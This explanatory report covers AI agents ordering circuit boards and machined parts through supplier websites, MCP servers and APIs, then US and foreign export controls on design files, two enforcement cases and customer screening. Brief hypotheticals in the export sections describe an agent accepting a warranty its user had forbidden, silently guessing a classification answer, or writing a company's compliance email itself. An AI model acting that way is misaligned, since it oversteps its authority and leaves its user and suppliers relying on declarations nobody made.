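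For small orders, it makes sense for an engineer to review the design only after the customer pays. Quotes are free and many never lead to a sale, so reviewing every upload would bring back much of the office work that instant quoting was meant to remove. However, the customer may learn about a fault days after paying.

PCB Directory's *JLCPCB Launches New Desktop/Mobile App as a Unified Platform* relays a story about a first-time JLCPCB customer who placed an order, got busy and missed the updates. By the time they looked again, JLCPCB had paused the order over design problems, and they had to resubmit the files. An agent that treated checkout as the end of the job would make the same mistake. It needs to keep watching the account or the customer's email until production starts.

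The price may change too. iRobotics' *Vendors*, a supplier list from a robotics group at the University of Illinois, notes that PCBWay, another Chinese manufacturer, may revise its automatic quotes after a manual review. Components that JLCPCB doesn't stock add further delay. The customer pays for them within an hour of ordering, and JLCPCB then takes one to three business days to review the request and normally another 9 to 20 to buy the parts. An agent with a fixed budget or deadline has to allow for these price changes and delays.

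*Autodesk Opens Fusion to AI Agents as SendCutSend Banks $110 Million* argues that this review is the main obstacle to full automation. A programming agent can fail thousands of times at almost no cost, whereas a failed part uses up metal, machine time and several days. The post suggests watching for suppliers that let an agent check whether a part can be made before paying for it. Xometry already provides manufacturability feedback with its quote, and JLCPCB's 3D-printing interface analyses a model's printability on upload, but neither has replaced the later review.

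These engineers are judging whether the factory can make the part. Export-control questions, identity checks and bans on certain items are separate hurdles.

### Ordering through the customer's browser

An agent can use a supplier's website much as a person does, by controlling a browser. SendCutSend has prepared for this more openly than most suppliers. It publishes three files for AI agents and updates them daily: an ordering guide; a catalogue of 178 materials, 151 pieces of hardware and 25 finishes; and engineering specifications, including the bending data an agent needs for the sensor's case.

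According to the guide, an agent can upload a file and see a price without logging in, but checkout requires an account. SendCutSend also instructs agents to automate checkout only with the user's explicit authorization. It does not specify whether the user must approve each order or can approve all future orders at once. The guide describes no technical barrier to unauthorized orders other than the login, so compliance depends largely on the agent.

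SendCutSend's ordering site restricts automated crawlers, but the company's guide treats browser automation differently when the user is logged in and directing the agent. Agents should wait at least a second between requests and take material data from the published files instead of the web pages.

Ordering through a browser can be the most closely supervised method, because the account belongs to a person who can watch the screen and receives the supplier's emails. But the person may also leave the agent to work in the background, and the supplier may be unable to tell whether anyone is watching.

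### A charger board, from CAD to a quote

Adom's *Fusion JLCPCB Export* documents a full run of this kind. Adom makes a tool that connects an AI agent to Autodesk Fusion and to the user's Chrome browser. The test design was a real four-layer board for a battery charger, measuring 26.4 by 50.4 mm. A single prompt asked the agent to export the files, take the board through JLCPCB's quotation pages and stop at the final review without ordering. The agent then worked through these steps:

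1. It exported the Gerber files, the bill of materials and the pick-and-place file from the board open in Fusion.
2. It uploaded the Gerber files. JLCPCB's software recognised the four layers, selected ordinary glass-fibre laminate and priced the bare board. This step also works without a login.
3. It switched on surface-mount assembly, chose the economy option and had the components placed on the top side only. JLCPCB requires a login to go further, so from here the agent needed the user's signed-in browser.
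4. It uploaded the other two files. JLCPCB matched the components to its stock by part number, but found no match for the through-hole jumpers and mounting pads.
5. It opened the placement preview, where the user could check the position and rotation of each component.
6. It reached the final quote of $106.57 and stopped before saving the order to the cart.

The unmatched items are less serious than they may look. The economy service places only surface-mounted parts, so it can't place through-hole jumpers, whose legs pass through the board. The customer can mark such items as "do not place" and solder them by hand later, search for a substitute, or order the part in advance. Somebody still has to decide which missing parts are harmless and which would stop the board from working.

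The login requirement stops anonymous sessions, but Adom's agent used a browser in which the user had already signed in. Adom says the tool can also sign the user in when necessary, including through a Google account. A login therefore links the order to somebody's account but doesn't show that a person is present.

The agent stopped before ordering because the user had told it to. It had filled in everything up to the cart, which left the checkout, a means of payment and any questions from JLCPCB. The run doesn't show whether the agent could have handled those, or whether the files would have passed JLCPCB's engineering review, since the agent never placed an order.

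People had also done much of the work beforehand. They had finished the board's design and entered the JLCPCB part number that each component in Fusion needed, which is why the matching went so smoothly. Without those numbers, the agent would have had to choose the parts itself, and a component with the right value can still come in the wrong package.

Adom's run is good evidence that an agent can take a finished design to a quote for assembled boards without anyone typing into a form, although Adom published it to promote its own tool and one board can't show how often the process fails. If the quote was for five boards, the minimum Verified Skill gives for assembly, each would cost about $21. Adom's listed charges don't include shipping or import duty.

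### Tool servers and payment links

Browsers are awkward for agents to use because websites change and forms differ between suppliers. Some newer services offer an MCP server instead, which lets an agent request quotes without opening a supplier's website. Drio's directory entry *Agent Fabrication Network (UFP) MCP server*, last updated in July 2026, describes the tools that one such service provides.

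The agent sends a design file to the Agent Fabrication Network and can specify 3D printing, machining, sheet metal or decals. The server requests quotes from several vendors and returns a ranked list of offers, each with a price, an estimated delivery time and a preview picture. If some vendors are slow, the agent can wait up to about 40 seconds more for their quotes. It can then narrow the offers by deadline, budget or country of dispatch, or compare up to four versions of the job, such as the same bracket in aluminium and steel. This makes suppliers easy to compare, which is useful if they set prices partly by customer.

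Once the user picks an offer, the agent creates an order and receives a link to a payment page. The server's instructions tell the agent to give this link to the user, who enters an email address and a delivery address there and pays. The network then places the order with the vendor automatically. None of the listed tools takes a card number, so an agent with these tools alone can't complete the purchase. This technical limit would matter much less if the user had also given the agent a browser and a payment card.

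After payment, the agent can use the server to check the order's status and see any questions from the maker. The agent is instructed to confirm its answer with the user before replying. The network removes contact details and links from the reply, then forwards it as plain text from its own account. This gives the customer some privacy, but a maker who is unsure about a part has to ask through the network and the customer's agent.

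The Agent Fabrication Network is at an early stage. Drio lists it as version 0.1.0, and its list of tools doesn't show whether anyone has completed an order through it. The server provides published data on materials but doesn't guarantee that a part is safe or suitable for its purpose, so the user and the agent have to judge that themselves.

Kiln, an open-source MCP server for 3D printing, lets users supervise each order less closely. It mainly lets agents run the user's own printers, but it can also send jobs to Craftcloud, a network of more than 150 manufacturing services. As described, the agent gets a quote, validates the address, confirms, places the order and tracks the parcel. Orders go through Kiln's hosted service, which enforces the user's spending limits. Kiln charges a 5 per cent fee, with a minimum of 25 cents and a maximum of $200 per order.

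A user who sets a spending limit for an agent need not examine every purchase as closely. The limit caps the financial damage from a mistake, but it doesn't restrict what the agent orders, so the agent could still buy a cheap part that doesn't fit or that the user would never have approved. For printing at home, Kiln by default requires a person's approval before each print, though the user can waive this for a time or for a particular printer.

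An early version of Kiln connected to Craftcloud more directly. According to Kiln's *Craftcloud Integration Is Live*, Craftcloud's public interface provided quotes and accepted orders without an API key, the code that identifies a program's owner to a service, so Kiln's developer could build the connection without first becoming an approved business customer. Other manufacturers are much stricter about who can connect.

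Fractory, which sells custom metal parts, is still building its MCP server and has opened a waiting list. It is considering functions such as pricing, order tracking and reordering, and plans to talk to customers before deciding what comes first.

### Ordering interfaces for approved companies

An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send requests directly to another's. With access to a manufacturer's ordering API, an agent can upload a design, get a price and place an order without using a web page. No person needs to act at the time of the order, so this route can involve the least supervision. Manufacturers control the use of this route by choosing who gets access.

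JLCPCB says on its site that it reviews every application for API access and doesn't approve all of them. It considers the applicant's previous orders, company and business situation. The basic level of access provides only prices. The higher level adds file uploads, ordering and tracking, and JLCPCB intends it for companies that have web developers, import from it regularly and can meet a monthly order volume. JLC3DP, the group's 3D-printing service, also reviews the applicant's business and expects a certain monthly volume. PCBWay also limits its API to partners, who apply by email, according to its *PCB Prototype the Easy Way*.

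These conditions would exclude a newly created account with no order history, whether a person or an agent had opened it. They do much less to control an agent inside a company that already has access. JLCPCB's *JLC API Platform* advertises automated purchase orders to such companies, so it is meant to let software place orders without a person involved. JLCPCB vets the company once, and the company decides which of its programs and employees can spend money.

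The company may also be ordering for somebody else. JLCPCB lists distributors among the API's users and says it will have no access to information about its API partners' customers, so a partner ordering for a customer may be the only business involved that knows who wanted the board.

The API may not cover the whole job either. JLCPCB lists interfaces for boards, solder-paste stencils, 3D prints and component data, but none specifically for assembly. PCBWay says its assembly interface is still under construction. An approved agent could order the sensor's bare board through JLCPCB's API, but it might still need to use the website, as Adom's agent did, to have the components soldered on.

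Eyalm321's *jlcpcb-mcp*, a volunteer-built MCP server with 28 tools, shows what an agent can do through the JLCPCB API. Anyone can use the tools that search for components and check stock and prices, but those for uploading designs, getting quotes and ordering require credentials from JLCPCB. Two of the ordering tools place real, paid orders, one for boards and stencils and the other for 3D prints. Both are off until the user changes a setting.

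The server can also retrieve the results of JLCPCB's engineering review and follow an order through production, so an agent could notice a paused order sooner than a busy customer would. JLCPCB's assembly stock is separate from the retail stock of its sister company, LCSC. A part may be out of stock at LCSC while JLCPCB has millions, and an agent that reads the wrong figure could redesign a circuit unnecessarily.

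Xometry's API is for workshops that make parts, not for buyers. It gives a workshop access to the jobs it has accepted, their files and production status and, with extra approval, new offers on the job board. Applicants have to give their partner name, and Xometry's *Retrieve All Jobs* directs them to the partner site for their access codes. An agent could use the API to help a workshop manage its jobs, but the documented functions don't include buying parts. The trade-news post on Fusion and SendCutSend cites Xometry's documentation for AI agents as a sign that software can take a design through to a finished part, but for buyers that documentation is much weaker evidence than the post suggests.

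Xometry offers a connection called PunchOut, which links its site to a company's purchasing software, such as SAP or Coupa. Once Xometry and the company's IT staff have set it up, employees can order parts from inside that software. Xometry sends these orders back to the software for approval. The company sets the approval rules, so it could require a manager's signature on every order or only on expensive ones.

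Agents are also starting to get access to these purchasing systems. Autodesk's *COOLORANGE brings ERP context to manufacturing design with the powerGate ERP Connector* (2026) describes an MCP server that lets an assistant check a company's stock and lead times and, with approval, start a purchasing request. A company with both connections could have an agent prepare much of an order and leave the final decision to an employee.

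### Where a person has to act

The table covers the customer's side of each route. After payment, the supplier's engineers may still stop an order whichever way it arrived.

| Route | What the agent does | Where a person must act | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website without a login | Gets a price for parts at SendCutSend or a bare board at JLCPCB | Nowhere, until checkout or the assembly step | Company rule: both then require an account |
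| Browser signed in to SendCutSend | Configures parts and, with authorization, checks out | Authorises the checkout | Company rule, which relies largely on the agent's compliance |
| Browser signed in to JLCPCB, as in Adom's run | Exports files, matches parts and reaches the final quote | Reviews the quote and places the order | User's choice, stated in the prompt |
| Agent Fabrication Network | Compares vendors, creates the order and relays questions | Enters an address and pays | Technical limit: the server has no payment tool |
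| Kiln and Craftcloud | Gets quotes, orders and tracks parcels | Sets the spending limits | User's choice, which Kiln's service enforces |
| JLCPCB's API | Orders bare boards, stencils and 3D prints | Obtains approval for the company and, in Eyalm321's server, switches ordering on | Company rule for access, user's choice for the switch |
| Xometry's PunchOut | Could prepare an order in the company's purchasing system | Approves the order where the company requires it | Rule of the buyer's own company |

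## Export controls on design files and parts

An agent that compares prices from suppliers in several countries sends each of them the design. If the design is for a controlled item, the customer may need a government licence before sending it, even if nobody orders a part. Two sets of US rules matter most. The State Department enforces the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), some military items and most ordinary goods.

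Online manufacturers rely mainly on the customer to know whether a file is export-controlled, so it is important to know who is answering when an AI agent fills in the form.

### When an upload is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export under the EAR to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". Items include technology, which may be a drawing, a CAD file or a spoken instruction. An American who uploads a controlled drawing to a factory's server in Shenzhen therefore exports it. If the same person uploads it to an American broker that keeps its files in the United States, the drawing hasn't left the country, but the broker exports it by forwarding it to a workshop abroad.

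Sharing a drawing can also count as an export, even if the drawing never leaves the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person in the country, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who isn't a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee.

The EAR and the ITAR treat a foreign person's nationality differently. Under the EAR, only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. Under the ITAR, every citizenship the person holds or has ever held counts, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. Suppose a machinist in Ohio on a work visa was born a Chinese citizen and later became a Canadian one. Letting the machinist open a controlled drawing is an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and China under the ITAR. Whether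 an American workshop may receive a file therefore depends partly on who works there.

### Classifying a part and its drawings

An exporter has to classify an item before deciding whether it needs a licence. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774* reproduces the order of the steps, which starts with the US Munitions List. If that list describes the item, even in a catch-all paragraph, the item is a defence article under the ITAR and the exporter can stop there. Its drawings are then "technical data", which eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines as information required to design, manufacture, assemble, test or repair a defence article, among other activities. The definition excludes information in the public domain and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

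If the Munitions List doesn't describe the item, the exporter turns to the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 9E515, for example, covers technology required to develop, produce or repair spacecraft. The 9 stands for aerospace and the E for technology. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the ECCN, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its rule on scope. Published information generally falls outside the EAR.

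The storeroom sensor would probably be EAR99. EAR99 items generally don't need a licence for China, according to a BIS order in the Federal Register (2023), so an agent could usually send the sensor's files to JLCPCB without one. The exporter may still need a licence if the files are going to an embargoed country or a listed company, or are for a prohibited use.

A very similar aluminium box could need a licence if an engineer had designed it specially for a satellite. The difference may be the part's purpose, which a STEP file doesn't have to include. An agent with only the file can't reliably classify the part, however well it understands the geometry. It also needs the project's history or an answer from someone who knows that history.

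### What encryption covers

Companies often store and send files through servers in other countries, so both regimes exempt encrypted files under certain conditions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, the data must be unclassified, and the encryption must meet a US federal standard or be at least as effective. The encryption must also be end-to-end, so that the file is unreadable between the sender and the intended recipient and no third party has the means to decrypt it. Nobody may intentionally store the file in China or any other country under a US arms embargo. Data passing through a country over the internet doesn't count as stored there.

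The ITAR version is stricter about who may receive the data. Under eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, the recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone authorized to receive the data. The sender may not intentionally send a file to a person in an embargoed country, even if the file is encrypted.

An engineer in Boston can use this exemption to send a drawing to a workshop in Texas through a server in Canada. The exemption is much less useful for getting a quote from a foreign factory, because the factory's software has to read the part's shape to price it. Once the factory decrypts the file, it has the technology, and the ITAR definition of an export includes some releases of previously encrypted data.

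Using an AI agent adds another transfer of design data to check against export controls. If the agent's language model runs on a provider's servers, the model has to receive the drawing, or a description of it, in readable form. The customer then needs to know where those servers are and whether the provider's foreign employees can see the data, even if the part is made locally.

### Rules in Europe and China, and lists of companies

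The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, works much like the EAR. Emailing listed technology to a factory outside the EU counts as an export, and so does making it available electronically to somebody there. Member states control military goods under their own laws.

A Chinese board maker also has to follow China's rules when it ships the finished board. China's Export Control Law covers dual-use goods, technology and related data. A temperature logger is unlikely to be covered, but the buyer's identity may matter even for an ordinary product. In April 2025 China banned exports of dual-use items to 16 US entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also put 11 US entities on its "unreliable entity list", which bars them from all China-related imports and exports, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension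 of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). While that ban is in force, a listed company couldn't buy even the sensor's board from JLCPCB without special permission. China has suspended both measures, most recently for two months from 10 November 2026.

The United States has its own lists, and how far they reach is unsettled. On 30 September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on companies on its Entity List to many of their foreign affiliates. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the rule applies when listed companies' combined direct or indirect ownership of an affiliate is at least 50 per cent. A workshop owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would therefore be restricted.

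The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule that November for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule is not in force in early December 2026, and the Entity List restrictions apply only to the listed entities and addresses, as the law firm Fenwick explains. If the suspension ends, a broker with thousands of workshops will have to know who owns each of the foreign ones. An agent would need the same information about a foreign supplier it finds on the open web, but would not have the broker's records.

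### How Fictiv and Xometry apply the law

Fictiv, which has employees and manufacturing partners in four countries, avoids most of these questions by refusing controlled data. It accepts only files classified as EAR99 or 9E991, a lightly controlled class of aircraft technology. By uploading a file, the customer warrants that the data doesn't need a licence for export to non-US persons. Fictiv may then ask the customer to choose a classification. If the customer chooses "ITAR" or an unsupported ECCN, Fictiv deletes the quote and removes the data from its servers.

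Fictiv's software also scans the text of technical drawings. If it finds wording that suggests export control, it shows the wording to the customer and requires an answer to the classification question. If it finds the term "ITAR", it deletes the quote and files. Fictiv may ask the question again when the customer reorders a part, because the part's intended use, and therefore its classification, may have changed.

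The scan can catch a controlled drawing when an engineer forgets about the warning in its corner. Fictiv says the scan is meant to limit inadvertent disclosures, and it asks customers to report any controlled file that the system misses. The software looks for words, so it can't establish that an unmarked part is uncontrolled. Deleting a file also can't reverse an export that has already happened, for example because a foreign employee opened the file first.

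Xometry accepts ITAR work and sends it only to suppliers it has approved for such work. The customer is supposed to select ITAR or EAR when ordering. If the customer doesn't, but the purchase order, drawing or specifications contain export wording, Xometry pauses the project, wherever it plans to make the part. Staff then contact the customer and, if still in doubt, treat the project as ITAR.

Many of these delays come from vague standard wording. Companies often print a notice on every drawing saying it "may" contain controlled data, so Xometry can't tell whether a particular drawing does. Xometry won't edit the drawing. It asks a "responsible stakeholder" at the customer's company for an email that gives the ECCN or confirms that the project isn't controlled. If the notice restricts sharing, Xometry also needs written consent before it can show the drawing to a supplier.

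If an honest customer's agent exports a drawing from a company template and places an order without considering its export-control notice, that notice could easily stop the job. The agent would do better to check the drawing for such notices before uploading it, and to ask the user for the classification.

Neither company describes a check that infers from a part's shape whether it is export-controlled. Xometry's quoting engine already predicts which industry a part is for, so it could in principle flag a part that looks like a rocket component but wasn't declared as controlled. But many uncontrolled parts would look similar, and someone would still have to ask the customer.

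### Quickparts and the quotes from Guangzhou

These procedures depend on manufacturers obeying warnings, and Quickparts, an on-demand manufacturer in the United States, disobeyed ones it saw. It belonged to 3D Systems, a 3D-printing company in South Carolina, and offered machining, moulding and prototypes. Customers uploaded designs to its web portal or emailed them to its staff. American employees forwarded many of the requests, with the drawings attached, to a Quickparts office in Guangzhou, where colleagues collected quotes from Chinese suppliers. Each email that contained controlled technology was an export, whether or not the customer placed an order.

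The customers didn't know about this. A defence contractor came forward after noticing that a quotation listed Asia as the place of manufacture, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $2.77 Million Penalty On 3d Printing Company* (2023). John Sonderman, who directed export enforcement at BIS, said the case would not have been possible if the contractor had not come forward.

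The *Order Relating to 3D Systems Corporation*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), shows that the first warnings did not stop unlicensed exports. In October 2015 Quickparts twice emailed spacecraft designs to Guangzhou. On 30 November a customer told Quickparts about possible violations and said it had reported them to the government. Quickparts sent more controlled designs in June 2016. In April 2017 a BIS agent explained the rules to a 3D Systems director, and BIS issued a warning letter the next day. The last unlicensed email to China was sent in February 2018.

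The US Bureau of Industry and Security charged 3D Systems with 19 violations of the Export Administration Regulations, and the company admitted the conduct. Six of the violations concerned drawings sent to China.

| Violations | Conduct | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Emailing spacecraft designs to Guangzhou without a licence | October 2015 |
| 4 | Emailing spacecraft and military electronics designs to Guangzhou with knowledge of a violation | June 2016 to February 2018 |
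| 4 | Storing emails with controlled designs on a server in Germany | January 2015 to June 2016 |
| 1 | Failing to keep the required records | January 2015 to February 2018 |
| 8 | Shipping controlled metal powder, worth about $182,000, to China | November 2016 to July 2019 |

The German violations show how easily a company can export a design without meaning to. 3D Systems kept a copy of its American email system on a server in Germany, so a controlled drawing crossed the border automatically when it reached an employee's inbox, even if nobody in Germany opened it.

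3D Systems settled with three U.S. departments in February 2023. It agreed to pay Commerce $2,777,570 and commission two outside audits. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban, which it suspended on condition that the company complied. The largest settlement was for alleged ITAR violations between 2012 and 2018, including exports to China and Germany and releases to foreign employees. According to the State Department's *U.S. Department of State Concludes $20,000,000 Settlement of Alleged Export Violations* (2023), the penalty was $20 million, half of which 3D Systems could spend on improving its own compliance.

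The Justice Department alleged that unlicensed exports to China in connection with NASA and Defense Department contracts had also violated the False Claims Act, which prohibits fraudulent claims for government money. 3D Systems agreed to pay $2.27 million in restitution. According to the Justice Department's *3D Printing Company to Pay Up to $4.54 Million*, it would owe another $2.27 million only if it failed to pay at least that much in penalties to the State and Commerce Departments. The Justice Department settlement resolved the allegations without a finding of liability.

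### Three companies with one mailbox

Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and US Prototype shared some officers and a rented mailbox in Wilmington, North Carolina. Quicksilver advertised 3D printing, moulding and sheet-metal work. In July 2017 it received about a dozen drawings and CAD files for parts of a prototype satellite, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges*. A Quicksilver employee had just signed a non-disclosure agreement that required compliance with export law. The purchase orders also prohibited Quicksilver from sending the data abroad without written consent and any necessary licence.

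The parts arrived in August with a shipping label and invoice showing they had come from China. Quicksilver had no licence to send the designs there. The customer's parent company, an aerospace and defence firm, alerted BIS in about February 2020, two and a half years after the delivery.

In March 2020 another customer, an engineering company, sent Quicksilver drawings and files, some of which carried an explicit ITAR warning. The invoice came from Zhongshan, in southern China, and investigators found that the drawings concerned military submersible equipment. In May 2021 Rapid Cut received drawings of ground equipment for a rocket, with an export warning on every page, and those drawings also ended up in China. These customers had identified the data as sensitive, so a drawing scanner would have had plenty of warning text to detect.

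On 7 June 2022 BIS denied the three companies their export privileges for 180 days. BIS included US Prototype because of its links with the other two. It acted on its investigators' evidence without a hearing, as the rules allow when a violation appears imminent. The order barred the companies from taking part in exports of anything subject to the EAR and barred others from helping them do so. An American customer's agent could therefore have broken the order by sending one of them a file bound for China.

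BIS renewed the order in December 2022 and again in June 2023. According to the Federal Register, investigators had by then identified more customers whose designs, some of them for firearm components, had gone to China. They also had evidence that someone in China with a Rapid Cut email address had told customers to cancel their orders and place them with a Chinese company instead, apparently to avoid the ban. The three companies replied that this person worked for the Chinese company, whose services Rapid Cut sold on commission. In the June renewal, BIS recognised the companies' efforts to improve and narrowed the ban to items on the Commerce Control List, so they could handle EAR99 work.

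In both cases the manufacturers broke the rules even though the customers had told the truth. The evidence was on a quotation and a shipping label, but someone working for the customer had to notice it and understand what it meant. An agent could do this routinely, if instructed to, by comparing the place of manufacture on every quote with the restrictions on the drawing. However, a manufacturer willing to break the law might not state the true place.

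The penalties worked because BIS could identify the companies and they had something to lose. 3D Systems had money, government work and an export business. Even the companies behind the rented mailbox had named officers, bank accounts and American customers. The person in China who redirected the orders was much harder for BIS to reach. A customer who gives a false name and a false declaration would pose a similar problem, since a declaration is useful only if it is true or if somebody can hold the customer responsible for it.

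### Who answers when an agent fills in the form

An agent can select "EAR99" on a form, but it can't bear legal responsibility for the answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define "foreign person" to cover human beings and organisations such as companies, partnerships and governments, but not software. Responsibility must therefore fall on somebody connected with the agent, such as its user, the user's employer or the company that supplied it.

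The closest legal analysis, Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, covers a different situation, in which a foreign user gets an American model to produce controlled technical data. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. The article concludes that, for a closed model, the exporter is most defensibly the company that developed and deployed it. It also notes that neither Commerce nor State had issued authoritative guidance on the question.

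The same test probably gives a different result for an order form. A customer who tells an agent to get prices from Shenzhen has decided to send the design abroad, while the model's developer may know nothing about the job. The customer, or the customer's employer, therefore fits the definition much better than the developer does. The case is less clear if the customer asks only for the cheapest supplier and the agent chooses the country, or if an intermediary sends the file to vendors the customer never sees.

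The customer can't escape responsibility by blaming the agent. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government doesn't have to prove intent. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, causing or aiding someone else's violation is also an offence under the EAR, so a wrong answer could make the customer liable for the manufacturer's export. Another provision prohibits making false or misleading statements to the Bureau or other officials, or concealing material facts from them.

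Knowledge makes a violation more serious, as it did for 3D Systems. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur, which the authorities can infer from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A user who told an agent to click through every compliance question without reading it would therefore struggle to plead ignorance. If the agent guessed the answer without mentioning the question, the user would have a better argument that they didn't know, but this would not protect them from strict civil liability.

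Fictiv's warranty is a promise by the customer, so an agent that accepts it also raises a question of contract law. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract doesn't lose its legal force merely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Attribution is straightforward when the user has authorised the order, but harder when the agent accepts a warranty that the user had told it not to accept.

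Agents that design parts create a further difficulty because their drawings may carry no export-control notice. An engineer at a defence company usually works on a project that somebody has already classified, and the company's template adds the notice. An agent working from a written request has no classification or template unless the user supplies them. According to Just Security, the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, and an ITAR expert helped assess the answers. Every model produced information likely to count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of defence article. The testers asked ordinary questions but didn't build anything, so the test doesn't show that the designs would have worked. A user could still end up with a controlled design without realising it.

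Having the agent classify its own design would only partly help. Just Security describes classification as hours of expert work that also depends on the recipient's location and nationality. Newer models may be better at comparing a design with the control lists, but they can't tell from a drawing who will open it at the factory. If it is unclear whether a part is controlled, it is safer for the agent to collect the facts and leave the declaration to a person who can check them.

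Existing forms don't enforce that arrangement. Xometry comes closest by requesting an email from a responsible stakeholder, someone with authority in the customer's company. But an agent with access to the company's mailbox could write that email too. Xometry would then have a declaration in the company's name without knowing whether anyone there had considered the question.

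## Screening customers and refusing prohibited items

A manufacturer can check the buyer against government lists, and it can look at the requested object and refuse to make it, so it doesn't have to rely only on what the customer or the customer's agent declares about an order.

Checking buyers against government lists is cheap and easy to automate, but it finds only people and companies already listed. Checking the object can stop an order for a complete gun or a recognisable gun part, but it works much less well for ordinary brackets, tubes and circuit boards, which have many possible uses.

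### Comparing the buyer with government lists

Three US departments keep lists of people and organisations that face trade restrictions. The Commerce Department's Denied Persons List names those that have lost their export privileges, and its Entity List names mostly foreign organisations that can receive certain US items only under licence. The State Department lists parties barred from trade in defence articles. The Treasury's main list covers people and organisations whose property American companies must block, so American companies generally can't sell them anything without the Treasury's permission.

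The Consolidated Screening List combines these lists in one free database. Staff can search it on a website, and a manufacturer's software can query it automatically for every new account. The search allows for differences in spelling, which helps with names transliterated from Chinese, Arabic or Russian but also produces matches with innocent people. Somebody then has to compare the address and other details. They also have to check which list the name is on, because some listings forbid a sale and others only require a licence.

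Screening customers by address can reveal links between companies that a name search might miss. For example, a search for the Wilmington mailbox listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* would connect Rapid Cut with US Prototype.

No general rule requires an American manufacturer to search the database before each sale. But the law prohibits certain dealings with listed parties, and a manufacturer that doesn't search risks civil liability even if it didn't know the customer was listed. The risk is smaller for domestic sales because most of the lists concern exports.

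| Rule | Sale inside the United States | Export from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's list of blocked parties | Applies | Applies |
| Commerce's Entity List and Denied Persons List | Generally don't apply if the item stays in the country | Apply |
| Controls on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons uses under the EAR | Generally don't apply if the item stays in the country | Apply, even to EAR99 items |
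| Federal licence to make guns for sale | Applies | Applies, usually with an export licence as well |

Even a domestic sale can violate export law if the seller knows that the customer is about to export the part illegally.

A broker that takes an order has to do most of this checking, because its workshops usually don't know who the customer is. Under Xometry Europe's *Terms and Conditions*, the workshops don't even learn the customer's country unless a separate agreement allows it.

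Screening changes little when an AI agent places the order, because the manufacturer still checks the account holder and the delivery address. The screening is therefore only as reliable as the manufacturer's knowledge of the person or company behind the account. A login or a working payment card gives the manufacturer a name to check, but doesn't prove that the name belongs to the person who wants the part.

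### Red flags and statements of use

For buyers who are not on any list, exporters can use the "know your customer" guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes with the EAR. The guidance describes red flags. A buyer may be reluctant to explain what the product is for, or may order something that doesn't fit its line of business. It may know little about the product but still want it, turn down routine installation and training, or give a freight forwarder as the final destination. An exporter can generally rely on what the customer has told it unless it sees a red flag, which it has to look into.

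BIS wrote much of this guidance for finished products, and it fits custom parts less well. A seller of industrial pumps knows what its pumps do and who normally buys them, but a sheet-metal shop has never seen the customer's bracket before and doesn't offer training in how to use it. Having no business background is another official red flag, yet many of the shop's honest customers are hobbyists who have none. The red flags that still work are those about the delivery address, the payment and the customer's answers.

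An order placed by an agent could raise a false red flag. If the manufacturer asks what a part is for and the user never told the agent, the agent can only give a vague answer, which is a warning sign under the guidance for exporters. An agent should therefore get a plain statement of the purpose from its user before ordering anything unusual.

Some export licences require an end-use statement, a signed declaration of who will use the item and for what. Ordinary orders rarely need one, but Xometry Europe asks for something similar. A business customer that wants parts shipped from Germany to a country outside the EU must email the tariff number and the intended use within two days of accepting the quote. Xometry UK's *Terms and Conditions of Sale* require the same information for goods that leave the EU. Neither clause requires supporting evidence.

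### What manufacturers refuse to make

Published policies agree most about weapons. Xometry UK forms no contract for an order that relates "in any way" to weapons or weapon parts, unless it has agreed otherwise in writing. It applies the same rule to illegal products and anything else it decides to forbid. Xometry Europe will consider weapons work only if the customer contacts it separately. If either company discovers a weapon part during production, it stops the work, and Xometry Europe also tries to recover its costs from the customer. Xometry has a separate firearms policy in the United States.

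FacFox, a 3D-printing bureau with factories in China, has the strictest rules. It has to comply with both Chinese law and the law where the customer lives, according to its *Legal explanation of our policy to prohibit orders of weapon*. China prohibits making imitation guns, as well as making real ones without a licence. An object can count as an imitation if it has the shape and colour of a real gun and is between half and all of its length. FacFox therefore refuses toy dart guns, paintball guns and combat knives along with firearms and their parts. US law allows imitation guns that carry an approved marking, so FacFox could reject an American's order for a costume prop that is legal in the US.

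FacFox checks for weapons twice. If it finds one before confirming the order, it refunds the money and sends a warning, and customers who keep trying lose their accounts. If it finds one during the security check at dispatch, it destroys the parts and keeps the payment. The courier FedEx also has a list of *Prohibited Items*, which includes gun parts, guns without serial numbers and any weapon made on a 3D printer.

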